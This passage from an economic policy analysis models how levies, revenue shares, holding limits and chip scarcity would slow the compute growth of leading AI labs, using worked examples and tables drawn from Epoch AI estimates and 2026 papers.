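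Anthropic may do much better. *Revenue per Megawatt & The AI Model Factory* (Tunguz, 2026) quotes a remark that Anthropic's revenue has gone as high as $50 million per megawatt. If that is a yearly figure, it comes to about $1.30 per dollar of compute, still well below $2. The number is second-hand and describes a peak.

So take a second company that earns 50 cents of revenue per dollar of compute. With the same 40% running costs, *m* is 0.3, and it needs 90 cents of outside finance per dollar of compute to double every year. The limits now look much weaker:

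| Limit on the second company | Growth factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 12 months |
| 20% revenue share, investors unmoved | 1.90 | 13 months |
| 50% levy on cash, investors unmoved | 1.85 | 14 months |
| 50% levy on cash, investors halve their funding | 1.40 | 25 months |

The last row is the same as for the company that funds itself. If investors expect the levy to take half of all future cash, they might well pay about half as much for the shares, so the levy would halve both sources of money. If they expect the government to repeal it in two years, they might hardly react.

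The second company is closer to the real labs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes lab budgets as largely financed by investors' expectations rather than current revenue, and calls for better data on how the cost of finance responds when models improve. An estimate of that response would be useful here, but nobody seems to have published one.

Outside money is also limited. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page reported that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Several of these companies supply the labs with compute or capital. If they have to borrow to keep building, they are less able to replace the money a levy takes from a lab.

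### What a late start costs

The company in the first example has 32 times its original compute after five years. The American case over Google's search engine took almost that long to get from the complaint to a decision on remedies. If a court then ordered the company to sell half its chips, the company would regain its previous size within a year. To return it to its size on the day of the complaint, the court would have to order it to sell 31 of every 32 chips.

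A levy also has less effect the later it starts. With a 50% levy from the beginning, the company has about 5.4 times its original compute after five years. If lawmakers spend those five years debating the levy, the company has 32 times its original compute, about six times as much. The levy would slow growth from then on but would not undo the head start.

The windfall clause is designed to take effect late. A company whose profit starts at $10 billion and doubles every year would pass the clause's first threshold, $120 billion, after about three years and seven months. It would take almost seven years to reach the 20% bracket, which starts at $1.2 trillion, and by then it would have about 120 times as much compute as it started with. Spending on research and chips would delay both dates.

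A temporary limit delays the company by a fixed amount of time. Suppose the 20% revenue share lasts three years and then stops, as OpenAI's payments to Microsoft will once they reach their reported cap. After five years the company has 16 times its original compute instead of 32, and it stays about 12 months behind where it would have been. An 11-day pause in purchases would put it 11 days behind. A single fine of 3% of a year's revenue would delay it by about two weeks.

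### When a 25% holding limit would take effect

Now suppose that no company may hold more than 25% of the world's compute. The leader starts with 10% and doubles every year, while everyone else's compute grows by 40% a year:

| Year | Leader | Everyone else | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| 1 | 20 | 126 | 14% |
| 2 | 40 | 176 | 18% |
| 3 | 80 | 247 | 24% |
| 4, without the limit | 160 | 346 | 32% |

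The leader reaches the limit after about three years and one month. To stay at 25%, it can then grow only as fast as everyone else, by 40% a year, so its doubling time rises from 12 months to about 25. The 50% levy would slow it by the same amount, but under this limit the leader keeps all its cash. It would probably spend the money on research and on getting more out of each chip. If its rivals bought the chips it could no longer buy, their compute would grow by more than 40% a year, and the leader's allowance would grow faster too.

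The 40% figure is well below recent growth. As of November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page put the increase in the world's computing capacity at 2.6-fold in a year. If that rate continued, a company that doubled its compute every year would fall from 10% of the total to under 8% in the first year, and the limit would never affect it.

The biggest labs' compute has been more than doubling every year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that its compute had grown about fourfold a year while the world's total tripled each year. If both rates continued, OpenAI would reach 25% of the total between late 2027 and early 2029, though Epoch AI warns that the evidence is too thin for stable trend lines.

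Depending on how "hold" is defined, a company could reach the limit years earlier or later. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a limit on ownership might have applied to Google at once. OpenAI owns very little of its hardware and would have been far below the limit, though the companies that rent compute to it might have been close. Epoch AI puts the combined share of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at 71%.

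A limit on *use* would need better measurements than outsiders have. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025, in chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100:

| Lab | Best estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
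| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

It isn't certain from these numbers which lab was the leader. A regulator could demand the real figures, but Google and Meta would still have to decide how much of a shared data centre to count as their AI lab's.

### Who bears a levy when chips are scarce?

The formula assumes that a company with less money buys fewer chips at the same price. If factories can't make more chips, a levy on every buyer may lower the price instead.

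Suppose chipmakers can produce 1 million chips this year and sell them for whatever buyers will pay. The leader has $20 billion to spend, Rival A has $12 billion and Rival B has $8 billion. All three spend everything they have:

| | No levy | 50% levy on all three | 50% levy on the leader only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending on chips | $40 billion | $20 billion | $30 billion |
| Price per chip | $40,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 |
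| Leader's chips | 500,000 | 500,000 | 333,000 |
| Rival A's chips | 300,000 | 300,000 | 400,000 |
| Rival B's chips | 200,000 | 200,000 | 267,000 |

If every company pays the levy, each gets the same number of chips it would have had without it. The government collects $20 billion, and the chipmakers lose $20 billion even though the levy isn't charged to them. If only the leader pays, Rival A moves into first place and the total number of chips stays the same.

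*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) advises lawmakers to consider who should bear the burden when choosing whether to tax AI developers, the companies that deploy AI or the owners of data centres. If the supply of chips is fixed, that choice matters less than it seems, because the companies that make the scarce part end up bearing any tax that every buyer faces.

An equal levy also preserves the ranking only if the companies depend equally on their earnings. If Rival A gets its $12 billion from investors and the others pay from taxable cash, a 50% levy cuts the leader's $20 billion to $10 billion but leaves Rival A with $12 billion, so Rival A overtakes the leader.

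Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks three scarce components of AI chips: high-bandwidth memory, the advanced logic wafers that do the calculations, and the packaging that joins the two. Memory was in shortest supply in May 2026. All three suppliers had effectively sold out, and the shortage was expected to last through 2027. Packaging had been the bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, but that shortage eased as the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC added capacity.

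Unlike this kind of memory and packaging, logic wafers are also used in phones and computers. Epoch AI estimates that four American chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took over 90% of the world's supply of the memory and packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of the advanced logic. They could have bought more logic by outbidding phone makers, but for more memory they would mostly have been bidding against one another.

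The supply of chips is roughly fixed for a year or so, but not for five years. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, a memory maker. A levy that lowered chip prices would make such investments less attractive, so the supply of chips would grow more slowly in later years. That delayed effect may be the main way a levy on all buyers would slow the industry.

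The surplus of servers that appeared in late November 2026 suggests the opposite. If suppliers have unsold stock, a company with less cash leaves more of it unsold, so the levy cuts purchases by roughly the amount the formula gives. Only six months earlier, Epoch AI had reported that hourly chip rental prices had risen by about 30% during the year. A legislator can't know whether a new tax will take effect during a surplus or while prices are rising.

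A chip shortage can also completely hide a limit's effect. If suppliers can deliver only enough chips for the company's compute to grow by 60% a year, its growth factor is 1.6 with or without the 20% revenue share, unless it would have used the revenue it gives up to outbid its rivals for chips.

### Slower growth and changing returns

The same limits do much more to a company that earns less from its hardware. These are the doubling times for companies with no outside finance:

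| Yearly revenue per dollar of compute | No limit | 20% revenue share | 50% levy on cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | 9 months | 12 months | 16 months |
| $2.00 | 12 months | 18 months | 25 months |
| $1.00 | 25 months | 46 months | 87 months |
| $0.50 | 87 months | No growth | Compute shrinks |

The drop is steep because every company has to spend 20 cents per dollar of compute to offset wear and tear before it can grow. At 50 cents of revenue, the company has 30 cents of cash, which leaves 10 cents for growth, and the revenue share takes all 10. If chips became obsolete twice as fast, even the company with $2 of revenue would need 14 months to double its compute without a limit and 25 months with the revenue share.

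A uniform levy is an awkward way to restrain the leader because it weighs most on companies that earn little from each chip, and these are more likely to be the leader's struggling rivals. Under the levy, the $3 company would grow by a factor of 2.6 in a year and the $1 company by 1.4, so the gap between them would widen by 86%, compared with 67% under the revenue share. The levy does slow how fast the leader pulls ahead, but it leaves the weaker rival growing by only 40% a year.

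Revenue per dollar of compute may fall as a company grows. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that compute at the leading companies has grown exponentially, but that this can continue only if revenue rises fast enough to justify the spending. If revenue reaches a ceiling, the gap in compute between the leaders and everyone else may shrink even without policy or contractual limits.

OpenAI's record up to 2025 shows no sign of this. Its revenue grew tenfold in two years while its compute, measured in power, grew 9.5-fold, so revenue per gigawatt stayed at about $10 billion. But its models also improved and the market grew over those two years, so the figures don't show that another gigawatt alone would have brought in another $10 billion. The figures also come from OpenAI, which published them to promote its business.

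Falling returns would also weaken the limits' effect over time. If every doubling of compute lowered revenue per dollar by 15%, the unlimited company would have about 15 times its original compute after five years, and the one under the 20% revenue share would have about 7 times. The gap would be a factor of 2.2, compared with 3 if returns stayed constant. It would be smaller because the limited company has less compute and so earns more from each dollar of hardware.

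Strong competition could push returns down much further. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models an economy after widespread automation. In that model, competition would drive the net return on AI hardware to zero if AI model owners could not charge a markup. In the formula, *m* would fall to 0.2, just enough to replace worn-out chips. Compute would stop growing even without a levy, and a tax on profit would raise very little.

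Returns might instead rise if AI speeds up its own development. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), growth becomes explosive when technological and economic feedback together overcome the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In one simple simulation from the paper, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity, or unlimited growth, within six years.

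*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that this process probably has not begun. By its rough calculation, research productivity would have to rise by 15% for each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index for the process to begin, but the actual gain is about 9%, even on a generous reading of Anthropic's staff survey. The paper predicts that this gain will increase. If AI doubled the example company's revenue per dollar to $4, with costs rising in proportion, its compute would double every 7 months. The revenue share would then add only about two months, compared with nearly six in the original example.

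Cheaper hardware has a similar effect. AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI. If customers kept paying the same for each unit of computing, the company under the revenue share would increase its computing power by 84% in the first year instead of 60%. Prices for AI services would probably fall too, so the company would keep only part of that gain.

### The limits against the four tests

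The table below applies the four tests from the beginning to each limit: whether it starts early enough, whether the company can shrink the quantity being measured, whether it slows growth every year, and whether it would last. The table treats limits that no government has adopted as if one had. Each entry describes a typical version of the limit, and a different rate or definition could change several entries.

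| Limit | Early enough? | Can the company shrink the measure? | Slower growth every year? | Would it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | No, profit must pass $120 billion | Yes, by spending more on research and chips | Barely, until profit passes $1.2 trillion | Uncertain, the parties could amend it or fight in court |
| OpenAI's profit cap | No, it counted only payouts | Yes, by reinvesting | Only if capital became scarcer | No, it ended in 2025 |
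| Microsoft's revenue share | Yes | Not easily | Yes, until payments reach the total cap | Partly, the companies have already capped it |
| Exclusive cloud supply | Yes | Not easily | Only while the supplier was short of capacity | No, the companies dropped it |
| Promises to pause | Only after a trigger | Yes, by using the chips for other work | No, at most a short delay | Weak, the company can rewrite them |
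| Profits tax with expensing | Yes | Yes, by buying chips | Hardly | Yes, unless lawmakers change it |
| Tax of 2–3% on sales or tokens | Yes | Partly | Slightly | Yes, unless lawmakers change it |
| Monopoly case | No, about five years | Depends on the order | Depends on the order | Yes, a court can enforce it |
| Compute thresholds | Yes | Yes, they ignore chips that aren't training a new model | No | Yes, but there is no cap to enforce |
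| Pauses on data-centre construction | Yes, for new sites | Yes, by building elsewhere | Mostly a delay | Usually for a year or so |
| Licences or ceilings for training | Yes | Yes, by using chips to serve customers | Only indirectly | Needs inspectors and regular updates |
| Holding limit of 25% | After about three years in the example | Yes, by renting, unless rented chips count | Yes, down to everyone else's rate | Companies would press to raise it |
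| Cap on new compute, with permits | Yes, if set below current growth | Not easily at home, but it could build abroad | Yes for the industry, less for a leader that can outbid others | Needs inspectors and probably other countries |
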